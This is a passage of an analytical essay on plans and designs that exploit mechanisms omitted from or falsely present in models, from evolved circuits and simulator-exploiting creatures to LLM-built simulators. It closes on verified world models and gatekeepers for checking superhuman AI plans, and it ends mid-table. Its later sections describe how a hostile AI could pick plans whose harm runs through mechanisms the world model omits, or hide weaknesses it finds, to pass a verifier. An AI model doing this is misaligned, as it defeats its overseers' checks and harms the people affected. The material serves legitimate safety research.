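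According to the standard digital description of the chip, the unconnected cells could not have affected the circuit. The researchers also ran a parameter sweep, simulating the circuit with many different time delays and stray capacitances, but none of the settings they tried reproduced its behaviour. An engineer who trusted these simulations would have rejected a working circuit. A version built from separate small chips also failed.

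Temperature also affected the circuit, which worked over the 10 °C range that occurred during the search but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded the best design onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed testing future designs on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would be a stress test on hardware instead of in a model.

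### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the circuits were built from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set an oscillator's timing, but this board had none. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so the score also rewarded strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

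Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by up to 30%. When the experimenters simulated these circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and these waves were sometimes steady enough during a two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The aerial was a set of metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the circuit and fell again if that person was earthed, which supported this explanation.

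A standard circuit simulation contains only the components and signals that an engineer enters. In such a simulation, these circuits would have had nothing to amplify and so would have produced no useful output.

Bird and Layzell argue that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible, because the programmer must specify beforehand which outside influences can reach the device. Another of their circuits shows that the hard part is thinking of the influence. The circuit stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure it, and it worked in a simulation that included the oscilloscope as a simple resistance. The threshold m was just as easy to add to the fish model once someone had thought of it.

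### Searches that exploit a simulator's errors

When a search runs inside a simulator, the easiest way to get a high score may be to exploit a mistake in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many such cases. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant for a short time step and then recalculates them. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the resulting errors, and swam at unrealistic speeds.

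A vibrating spring without friction shows how this can happen. Its energy should stay constant. But if ω is the rate of vibration in radians per second and Δt is the time step, each step of Euler's method multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)².

When ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by only 1% over 100 steps. If the spring vibrates ten times as fast, its energy grows to 2.7 times its initial value over 100 steps. The simulator is therefore nearly right for slow movements but adds spurious energy to fast ones.

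In 1997, Robert Feldt ran a search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It almost immediately produced seemingly near-perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers, and Feldt became suspicious because the problem should have been much harder. The solutions applied a dangerously large force, whose value overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

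Programmers can inspect the equations in simulators like these, but a learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a game-playing program inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom. The program found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing, which would not work in the real game.

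Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published network that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Singh trained new versions of the network on the 10,000 recorded steps that its creators had released, then trained walking controllers inside three of these versions. For comparison, another controller learned inside the original network. The final test took place in a separate physics simulator.

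| Where the controller learned | Score in its own simulator | Falls in the physics simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Released network | 2.07 | 10% of episodes |
| New version 1 | 5.13 | All |
| New version 2 | 3.95 | All |
| New version 3 | 3.79 | All |

The recording that the new versions learned from contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of their simulated episodes ended in one. Training pushed the controllers into states far from anything in the recording, where the networks wrongly predicted that the robot would stay up.

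Better predictions did not fix the problem. Singh gave 18 copies of the released network a little more training on data from the physics simulator. All 18 then predicted more accurately both one and eight steps ahead, but controllers trained in 13 of them failed to walk properly. The evidence comes from one author and one robot, with no hardware tests, and Singh acknowledges avoidable flaws in the new networks. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a simulator only by how well it matches past records, since a search can reach states that those records do not cover.

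The errors are not always serious. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that robot controllers trained in a learned simulator often worked well on the real robot despite visible mistakes in the simulation.

### Omitted mechanisms and false ones

Thompson's circuit relied on a mechanism that the model omitted, whereas Sims's swimmers relied on a false mechanism, one that acts in the model but not in the world. The two kinds of mechanism have opposite effects on a test.

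| Design or plan | Result in the simulator | Result in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Fails | Works |
| Sims's fast swimmers | Work | Would fail |
| A plan with an omitted harmful side effect | Works | May work at first, but does harm |

The distinction is less clear when a model omits something that would have made a plan fail. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, discusses a simulator that leaves out some of the complicated ways water swirls around a moving tail. The study suggests that a search will exploit this omission, because "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The researchers never tried an unrestricted controller on the real robot, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Model A's false prediction that a very small fish stock will recover also comes from an omission.

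A stress test in simulation can often catch a false mechanism. In the spring example, halving the time step over the same simulated period reduces the energy growth from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.6, and a step one tenth as long reduces it to 1.1. Real energy would not depend on the programmer's choice of step, so the growth must be a simulation error. An analyst who varied only the creature's weight and the density of the water could miss this error, because every run would use the same time step.

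Comparing simulators also helps if they do not share the error. Singh's physics simulator exposed the falls that the learned ones had missed. Another useful check was to take the creators' own controller, which already walked well in the physics simulator, and run it inside each learned simulator. Among the 18 copies and the original, the results of this check predicted which simulators would produce good controllers better than accuracy eight steps ahead did. The check requires a controller that people already trust, and it may mainly measure how far each copy had moved from the original network. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a more direct check, a monitor that tests for false contact physics while simulated robots carry out their tasks.

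None of these checks can directly reveal a mechanism that every simulator leaves out. A device that works in the world but fails in simulation, as Thompson's circuit did, may be an indirect sign of one. But a plan that works in both gives no such sign, even if it also does harm through a process missing from the model.

Physical trials can reveal that harm if it appears soon enough. *SEAR* (2026) lists problems that simulation missed but practice on real robots exposed, including a squeezed banana and worn-through gripper pads. During the hardware experiments in *The Open Ant* (2026), a walking robot wore holes in its feet. A controller in the same project had also exploited a false mechanism in simulation, earning high rewards by jittering the robot's feet in a way that the physical robot could not reproduce. Testing on hardware exposed both problems, but a short trial might have caught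 only the jittering, since the holes took time to form.

### How often a search ends up relying on an omission

The evolved circuits show that a search can use an omitted mechanism without understanding it. In Thompson's experiment, this took 250,000 tests on real hardware. A search confined to a simulator could not have found the same circuit, because designs that relied on the missing physics would not have scored higher for it. A planner that could not run such tests would have to know about the mechanism in some other way, as a superhuman planner might.

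The experiments don't show how often a plan would depend on an omission in the model, because their conditions made this unusually likely. Thompson deliberately removed the usual restrictions on circuit design, and the oscillator experiment excluded the component that normally sets the timing. The devices were also tiny compared with a reservoir system or an economy, and the experimenters could test them repeatedly.

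The published collections can't show how common these failures are either. Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection, and Dharna and colleagues present 26 selected anecdotes. Neither collection counts the searches that produced ordinary solutions, so the cases establish only that these failures happen in many kinds of search.

### Restricting designs to what the model covers

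Chip designers avoid relying on physics outside their models by using a clock or similar signals to make each gate settle at 0 or 1 before its inputs change again. This constraint keeps the simple digital description accurate, even though the gates are made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Thompson's search did not have to follow the constraint, so the digital description no longer applied.

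The robotic fish project used the same idea. Its controller could adjust only a handful of numbers describing the swimming motion, so the simulator had to be accurate only for the motions those numbers could produce. Such a simulator is much easier to build than one that is accurate for everything a fish might do.

Restrictions also rule out some good designs. Bird and Layzell accept that restrictions would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but point out that they could also prevent the search from finding new kinds of sensor. Accepting that limit will often make sense for someone who needs a safe plan more than an original one.

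The method works only if people know where their model stops being accurate. The ozone modellers of 1980 could not have set such a limit, because they did not know that their gas-phase equations failed in air cold enough for polar clouds to form.

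## Whether language models can supply the missing mechanism

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to write text and computer code. Its training text covers far more fields than any team of modellers knows, so it might name a process the team has not thought of. Researchers already use language models to write simulators, break them into parts, and turn a planner's description into equations. Some of these projects give the language model most of the structure at the start, so their success is only weak evidence that it could find a missing mechanism.

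### How G-Sim builds a simulator

Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, describe a system that works in a loop.

1. People give a language model a written description of what they want to simulate, with the outline of a Python program. The language model fills in the outline. It chooses the simulator's parts, such as patient arrivals and bed allocation, and the causal links between them.
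2. A separate search fits the numbers to data, because language models are unreliable at estimating quantities. One option is an evolutionary search for the best single set of values. The other is simulation-based inference, in which a neural network estimates how probable different values are.
3. The system compares the fitted simulator with data it has held back and measures the misfit for each variable.
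4. It passes the misfit to the language model as a written message. The message might report, for instance, that the simulator has too many patients in intensive care at weekends, and suggest a factor that varies over time. The language model then proposes a new structure.

The loop ends when it reaches its round limit or the fit stops improving, and the system keeps the simulator that fits best. Unlike a parameter sweep, this procedure changes the equations. Nobody has to write the alternatives beforehand, as they do for the switches in the Ebola model.

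Simulation-based inference gives a range for each number, but Holt and colleagues warn that these ranges assume the model's structure is right. The ranges therefore leave out uncertainty about the structure.

### Test systems that textbooks describe

The team tested G-Sim on data from three hand-built simulators, which modeled an epidemic, a retailer whose orders arrive late (based on the "beer game" used in business teaching), and a hospital with three diseases and two kinds of bed. For each test, the team started the true simulator and the candidate from the same state many times and compared the outcomes one step later. They scored the match by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of outcomes must be shifted to match the other, so lower is better.

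| Method | Epidemic | Retailer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, a neural network trained on the data alone | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| First proposal, numbers not fitted | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| First proposal, evolutionary search | 0.47 | 9.89 | 103 |
| Full loop, evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| Full loop, simulation-based inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

The team also tried two other neural networks and two methods that search for equations directly, and none of them beat the transformer. G-Sim clearly did better than all five on the epidemic and the hospital. Its lead on the retailer is uncertain because its results varied a lot across five runs.

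Revising the structure seems to have helped little in two of the three cases. With evolutionary search, the full loop did about as well as the fitted first proposal on both the epidemic and the hospital. The big improvement on the hospital came with simulation-based inference, and may be due as much to better fitting as to a better structure.

The first proposals were good partly because the instructions contained so much. For the epidemic, they named a "COVID SIR environment" and listed as its variables the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people, which are the three groups in SIR, the standard textbook model of an epidemic. For the retailer, they named the beer game and listed the stock, the shipments in transit and the unfilled orders. G-Sim recovered the true causal links with accuracy scores of 95.5% for the epidemic and 100% for the hospital, but these scores mainly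 show that a language model can write out a well-known model when told its name or its rules.

In a log from the epidemic task, the language model was also asked to improve the fit, and it proposed extra randomness in recoveries and a recovery rate that depends on the share of people infected. The true simulator has neither. A loop that rewards a closer fit can add false mechanisms as well as find missing ones.

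Holt and colleagues then simulated lockdowns, which did not appear in the data. They multiplied the infection rate by a factor between 0.05 and 0.3 in both G-Sim's simulator and the true simulator, and G-Sim's results followed the true results closely. This is good evidence that a simulator with the right structure can extrapolate. But the researchers supplied the lockdown's mechanism themselves, so the test could not reveal a side effect they had not thought of.

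### The coverage assumption

G-Sim can succeed only if the language model sometimes proposes an adequate structure. Holt and colleagues state this as an assumption:

p(λ | K) ≥ α > 0 for every adequate structure λ.

Here K is the description and background knowledge that people provide, and p is the probability that the language model proposes λ when asked. If proposals are independent and p is at least α for a given adequate structure, the chance that n proposals all miss it is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 1%, 300 proposals reduce that chance to at most about 5%. With α at 0.01%, the same reduction takes about 30,000 proposals. If p is zero, no number of proposals is enough, and the search for numbers cannot help because it only adjusts numbers within the structures already proposed.

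The team lists three ways the assumption can fail. The language model's training text and the background material may both omit the relevant field. The instructions may be so restrictive that they exclude the right structure. Or the system may depend on processes that people have rarely written about. The suggested remedies include better instructions, further training, reference texts, and having an expert add the missing part by hand, which works only if the expert already knows what is missing.

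A mechanism that nobody has thought of belongs to the third group, but its parts may be well documented. By 1984, scientists had published observations of polar clouds, and chemists knew which compounds store chlorine. A language model trained on that literature might have connected the two. An experiment could test whether it would do so once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

Even if the language model proposes the right mechanism, the loop may discard it. Records from years of plenty fit the fish models with and without a threshold about equally well, so chance may decide which one G-Sim keeps. Holt and colleagues suggest that a rule such as preferring the simpler structure may be needed in such cases, but here that rule would remove the threshold. They also mention keeping a set of competing structures, which is much better for a stress test because analysts can test the plan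 on a model with the threshold even though the records do not favour it.

### Changing mechanisms in simulators that people supply

Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, start with simulators that already exist. In their system, MechSim, language models read a simulator's definition and documentation and draw a graph of its variables, links and assumptions. They can then check an explanation by changing one assumption or mechanism and running the simulator again:

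effect = average outcome after the change − average outcome before it.

For example, a simulator may predict that closing schools lowers the peak of an epidemic. Changing its assumptions one at a time could show whether the prediction depends on children infecting one another or on how the modellers set up contacts between people. Dobson's team made similar comparisons by hand for the reservoirs.

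The researchers gave MechSim six simulators of COVID-19, four of supply chains and five of measles. In one task it ranked six to nine policies, with a more detailed simulator standing in for the real world. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, 82% of MechSim's top three COVID-19 policies were among those that did best in the detailed simulator. The best of three other reasoning methods reached 71%. For measles, MechSim did worse than one of the other methods, scoring 61% against 72%.

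In another task, MechSim chose which simulator to trust for a forecast. It had or tied for the lowest regret in 16 of 18 comparisons. Its explanations scored best on 31 of 36 measures, although the judges were themselves language models.

These results suggest that language models can help planners compare the mechanisms they already have. But the forecasting task measures regret against the best simulator in the supplied set, so MechSim could have zero regret even if all six COVID-19 simulators lacked the process that mattered most.

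The measles task came closer to the question of missing mechanisms, because the supplied simulators tracked groups of people while the detailed one followed individuals. The researchers scored the ranking of policies, but the same set-up could be used to ask the language models what the simpler simulators leave out.

### Drafting a model from a planner's description

Planners often know much about a system that they cannot put into equations. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 Instant could write the equations for them. In their procedure, the language model turns a description into a list of variables and equations, adds the viewpoints of different groups, merges these into one model and writes it in Python. The researchers check each step and ask for corrections. They ran each case four times.

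One case was a standard example with public code, in which a town pollutes a lake. The language model found almost every part on the first attempt, but in three of the four runs it mishandled the threshold beyond which the lake cannot recover.

The other case was a wind-power company that promises electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it delivers less. The researchers gave the language model either a full description or a brief one that left out the penalty. With the brief description, the first drafts contained none of the ten constants in the researchers' reference model, one of which was the size of the penalty. The researchers then supplied what was missing, and this first step took an average of 4.5 corrections, compared with 0.8 when the description was full.

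If the model leaves out the penalty, a planner's automatic search for the most profitable bid would choose to promise electricity that the company cannot deliver. Suppose the price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the turbines will produce 300 megawatt-hours. A company that promises 300 earns $15,000. In a model that pays for the promised amount and has no penalty, promising 600 earns $30,000. A penalty of $80 for each missing megawatt-hour would cost the company $24,000 and leave it with only $6,000.

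This case is only weak evidence that language models cannot find omissions. The researchers asked for a formal version of the description and did not ask what was missing from it. They also preferred the faster Instant model to the slower Thinking version, partly because the Thinking version kept adding components that were not in the description. In one run, they corrected a draft because it included long-term changes in quantities that their reference model held constant. Such additions are errors when reproducing a reference model, but analysts running a stress test may need them.

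Pei and colleagues hope that language models will also suggest viewpoints that planners overlook. Their experiment could not test this well, because they chose the two viewpoints for each problem beforehand to keep the runs comparable.

Language models do much better when the description is complete. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) presents 84 tasks in which a language model turns a text description into a simulation of a machine, such as a pendulum or a simple vehicle. A program then compares the simulation with an expert's version, checking how the parts are connected, then their numerical values, and also how the machine moves.

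| Language model | Right connections, rigid machines | Everything right, rigid machines | Everything right, flexible machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.2% | 91.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| gemma4:31b | 94.3% | 81.1% | 52.1% |

For rigid machines, the best language models nearly always get the structure right, and most of their mistakes are in the numbers. They are also improving so quickly that Gerstmayr and colleagues had to write harder tasks, because recent models had solved nearly all of the earlier ones. But the benchmark measures only how well a language model can write down a mechanism that the text fully describes, so it doesn't show how often one would think of a mechanism that nobody has mentioned.

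### Many proposals from one language model

Asking a language model for more proposals takes little effort, but the formula (1 − α)ⁿ holds only if the proposals are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a language model's training enables it to propose a certain mechanism. If it does, each proposal has a 10% chance of including the mechanism; otherwise, none will. Overall, a single proposal has a 5% chance of including it. The table compares this case with proposals that each have an independent 5% chance.

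| Number of proposals | Found, if proposals are independent | Found, if they share the same training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

With shared training, the chance of finding the mechanism never rises above 50%. A second language model would raise this limit to 75% if its gaps were unrelated to those of the first, and would not raise it at all if the gaps were the same. Companies train their language models on much of the same public text, so the actual limit is probably somewhere in between. As with climate models, the effective number of independent sources may be far smaller than the number consulted.

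Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) write in *Discovery Foundation Models* that "independence is not binary" when checking scientific claims, since two reviewers can be built on the same language model and two simulators can share assumptions. They recommend that researchers report how their checks differ, for instance in data, type of model, institution or method, instead of just counting them. By that standard, 500 proposals from one language model come from a single source, while one suggestion each from an ecologist, a fisherman and a language model might count as three sources.

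Agreement between runs can also mislead. Pei and colleagues count it as a strength that their finished programs behaved identically across runs once random inputs were held fixed. But they had corrected every run until it matched the same reference, so the agreement shows little about whether the runs would have left out the same things without correction.

### The withheld-mechanism test

Researchers could measure directly how often a language model supplies a missing mechanism.

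1. They choose a system that they understand fully, such as a detailed simulator, and pick one mechanism to hide.
2. They remove it from the description and from the simplified model that they give to the AI.
3. They generate data from the full system, but only under conditions in which the hidden mechanism has almost no effect.
4. They describe a plan and ask the AI for a fixed number of processes that could make it fail. The AI must commit to its list before it sees any later data.
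5. They count how often the list contains the hidden mechanism, over many systems.

For the fish stock, the researchers would generate records from the model with a threshold while the stock stays between 80 and 100, then give the AI the model without one. To count as a hit, an entry would have to state that growth turns negative when the stock is small. A vague entry such as "the population may behave unexpectedly" should not count. For larger systems, the researchers could compare graphs of parts and links, as Gerstmayr and colleagues do for machines.

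Yang, Yin and Wu propose tests of this general kind. They argue that benchmarks for scientific discovery should withhold or corrupt the structure an AI is supposed to find, for example by hiding a variable or supplying a wrong causal graph. They would also keep whole mechanisms out of the training tasks, since a test that pairs a new topic with a familiar mechanism is too easy. They note that existing benchmarks already cover parts of this design.

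The electricity case comes close to such a test by accident. The researchers left out a mechanism they knew about, and the first drafts did not include it. In a proper test, researchers would ask explicitly for missing mechanisms, use stronger language models and cover many systems. If an AI found the missing mechanism in 15 of 20 systems, its estimated success rate would be 75%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 100 systems and the same success rate, the standard error would be about 4 points.

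The test also needs a penalty for false alarms, because an AI that lists a thousand processes will often include the right one. Yang, Yin and Wu make a similar point about an AI that starts a research programme for every unexplained anomaly. Researchers could include some systems with nothing removed, and compare the AI's lists with those of human experts given the same material.

Recall is harder to rule out. Ecology textbooks describe thresholds in animal populations, so a language model that names one may only be repeating what it learned in training. Its answer is still useful to a planner who has not read those textbooks, and many of the mechanisms left out in practice are already documented in this way. To test whether a language model can discover a mechanism, researchers could invent mechanisms for imaginary systems. They could also train a language model only on text from before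 a real discovery, such as chemistry published up to 1984, and ask it what might happen to ozone over Antarctica.

Running the test with several language models would show how often they miss the same mechanisms. Suppose two of them each miss 40% of the hidden mechanisms. If their misses are independent, they will both miss the same 16% of mechanisms. If they both miss the same 35%, the second language model finds only one in eight of the mechanisms that the first missed.

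If analysts measured how often an AI finds missing mechanisms, they could draw a conclusion from a search that finds nothing, which they cannot do from clean simulation runs. Suppose again that an analyst gives a 10% chance that the fish stock has a threshold. Suppose also that an AI finds such mechanisms 75% of the time when they exist, raises no false alarms and reports its findings honestly. If it reports nothing, the probability of a threshold falls to 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7%.

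The true figure could be higher than 2.7%, because researchers can hide only mechanisms they already know or can invent. An AI that finds 75% of those may find far fewer of the mechanisms nobody has described.

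## Checking a superhuman planner's plan against a world model

Language models can help planners find missing mechanisms if they report what they find. The problem is harder when the plan comes from an AI that understands the world better than its reviewers do, and nobody knows whether to trust it. Some AI safety researchers want to check such plans against a world model, a mathematical description of the world, before anyone carries them out. But the AI, like the fleet owner, could know of a harm that the world model omits.

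### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a powerful AI is safe. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, for example, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which needs three components:

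- a world model, which describes what would follow from anything the AI proposes;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the proposal meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because its output reaches the world only after the verifier has approved it.

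One of their examples is an AI that designs geoengineering schemes. The specification requires a stable climate and healthy ecosystems, and the world model describes how the climate responds to different interventions. Suppose the AI proposes to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. If the world model contains no ozone chemistry, the verifier could approve the scheme even if reactions on the particles' surfaces would destroy ozone.

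Dalrymple and colleagues' definition excludes such a model because it requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects" that matter to the specification. But builders can't tell from the definition whether their model meets it, and the ozone modellers of 1980 could sincerely have believed that theirs did.

The proposal ranks world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (the specification must hold in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator is level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are level 3, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics are level 4. A level 4 model of the stratosphere would have included the cloud reactions, because they follow from known physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that building and verifying such models would take an immense amount of computing.

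### Allowing for errors in the world model

The framework doesn't assume that people know exactly how the world works. The verifier can check a plan against a whole set of models M and require that

P(the plan breaks the specification, according to m) ≤ δ for every model m in M,

where δ is the largest risk that society will accept. Suppose analysts know only that the chance of a dry year is between 10% and 30%, and a water plan fails in a fifth of dry years. Its risk of failure is then between 2% and 6%. If δ is 5%, the verifier rejects the plan, because at least one distribution in the set puts the risk too high.

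A model can also use deliberately loose bounds. It might put a reservoir's level in August between 40% and 80% rather than at exactly 62%. If the true level always lies within the bounds, a proof that covers the whole range also holds for the real reservoir. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way, since nobody can predict exactly what they will do. The model would include the ways a person might behave, and the verifier would check the plan against each one.

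They also give a simple formula for the remaining error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proven safe for n steps will be safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving plans for a limited time and rechecking them before they continue. While a plan runs, a monitor would compare observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two disagreed.

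However, ε depends on who chooses the plan. Suppose an AI can choose from 1,000 plans, of which 100 do harm through processes in the world model and ten do harm through a process it omits. A perfect verifier rejects only the 100. An AI picking at random from the other 900 would do harm about 1% of the time, but an AI that knows which ten are harmful, and wants the harm, can pick one of them every time. An error rate estimated from ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence about plans that a hostile expert has selected.

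Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry that the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI can make complicated plans that reliably work, as a dangerous AI would need to, then people can create sufficiently accurate world models. But the AI's success would show only that an accurate model can exist inside the AI, and reviewers need one that they can read and trust.

### What critics object to

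Critics of the proposal point out that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer system that helped it land. Their proof ruled out certain design errors, but it did not cover the Martian atmosphere or a defective transistor, so it could not guarantee a safe landing.

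The critics also think the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple one. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating trillions of more complicated cells for years, starting from measurements that nobody can make. Even if a proof about a machine were correct, the buyer would still have to verify that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

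Defenders reply that an inexact model can still be accurate if its bounds contain the truth, and that for many questions it can leave out most of the detail. They say short approval periods and monitoring give further protection. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one the assumptions are at least written down where others can challenge them.

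Using loose bounds deals well with the objection about detail, since a bridge engineer doesn't need to track every atom in the steel. It works less well for omitted mechanisms, because the bounds protect people only if they are loose enough to cover the effects of whatever the model leaves out. Ozone modellers who allowed for errors in all their reaction rates still predicted a range of losses far below the one seen in Antarctica. Critics have also asked for a working demonstration on an open-ended problem, and no one has yet provided one.

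### A British programme changes direction

The main attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in 2024, with David Dalrymple as its first director, and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its output.

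In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

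Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from training AI to building tools for modelling and proof, and that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems and the climate remain a later goal. Ammann writes that the aim there may have to shift "from correctness to consistency" because their causal structure is uncertain. A consistency check can find contradictions among a model's assumptions, but it can miss an omitted mechanism, since a model without ozone chemistry can still be consistent.

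Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because programmers can write down everything a piece of software is supposed to do. But starting there leaves the hardest part of the original proposal, a trustworthy model of the open world, largely untested.

Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, still supports that part. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says a world model should be a basis for proofs instead of a simulator. It would not predict the weather 15 years ahead, but it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He expects known science to be essentially right at the scale of human infrastructure. The ozone hole is a reason for caution, because its causes were consistent with known laws but chemists had not worked out what those laws implied for cold air over Antarctica.

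Dalrymple also describes a way to limit what an untrusted AI can do with its knowledge. People would give it only problems with a single correct answer, adding a ranked list of about fifty tie-breakers if necessary. Of the 1,000 plans above, 900 pass the check, so a hostile AI can choose among them. If only one plan can pass, the AI can either supply it or refuse. He guesses that such tasks generate 5–12% of GDP.

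This is a strong defence against a planner that picks harmful plans on purpose, but it doesn't correct a faulty model. In model A of the fish stock, the problem of finding the share that gives the highest steady catch has one answer, 0.25 a year, but catching that share destroys the stock in model B.

### The rocket and the moving Moon

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, explain why a model without the relevant process can't settle an argument about it. In their example, Alice points a rocket at the Moon, and Bob predicts that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon would show the rocket landing whether or not Bob was right. A model can test his argument only if it lets the Moon move and includes the rocket's travel time, though it need not be accurate in other respects.

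They apply this to the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme by an AI, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether the claim is true. One step in the argument for it is that a powerful AI could get round restrictions by doing something its designers had not foreseen. A model that could test this step must therefore allow for dynamics that the model's own designer did not know about. Most simulated environments don't, because their designers decide in advance what can happen and treat any exploited bug as cheating.

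Researchers also want a model simple enough for experts to prove which strategies are best. Every condition that makes a model informative also complicates it, and none of the informative examples Kovarik and colleagues list is simple enough. They conclude that extinction risk from AI, if it exists, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

That conclusion concerns formal models of an extreme case, and they note that researchers may be able to study parts of the problem separately. The reasoning about the Moon applies directly to reviewing plans, both to proofs based on a world model and to clean simulations.

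To build an environment with unknown dynamics, Kovarik and colleagues also suggest adding important rules and keeping them secret from the AI's designer. Researchers could test reviewers in a similar way. One team would leave a mechanism out of the world model and tell only the AI about it, and another team would try to judge the AI's plans.

### An attack that expert reviewers had missed

This matters because AI systems can notice things that human experts have overlooked, as a result in cryptography shows. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that effectively halves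 the strength of HAWK's keys.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The AI took about 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). People mainly managed the project and checked the computations. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real messages.

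HAWK's reviewers had its complete definition, and the weakness followed from that definition alone. The AI worked out a consequence that the experts had missed, and a thorough enough analysis of HAWK could have found the same attack. The fish stock case is different because model A omits the real stock's threshold, so no analysis of model A alone could find it.

Cryptographers can also check an attack once they have seen it, by following the mathematics and running the computations, whereas a warning that a plan will damage an ecosystem may take decades to confirm. Anthropic's researchers asked for weaknesses and received an answer, but an AI with its own reasons for wanting a plan approved might find a weakness in the world model and not report it.

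HAWK is therefore good evidence that an AI can out-think expert reviewers on a well-defined problem, but only indirect evidence about open-ended plans. Better reasoning can also reveal mechanisms that models leave out. Kovarik and colleagues argue that an AI might surprise people because physics is incomplete and because people have not worked out everything that known laws imply. The reactions behind the ozone hole followed from known laws, so an AI that had worked them out would have found a mechanism missing from every model.

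### Four kinds of plan

How much a planner can hide depends on which of the plan's effects occur through a mechanism the world model omits. In the table, "benefit" means whatever the planner offers the reviewers as a reason to approve the plan.

| Benefit runs through | Harm runs through | The simulation shows | Reviewers can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modelled process | A modelled process | Benefit and harm | The harm |
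| An omitted mechanism | A modelled process | Harm and no benefit | The harm, and a forecast that disagrees with the simulation |
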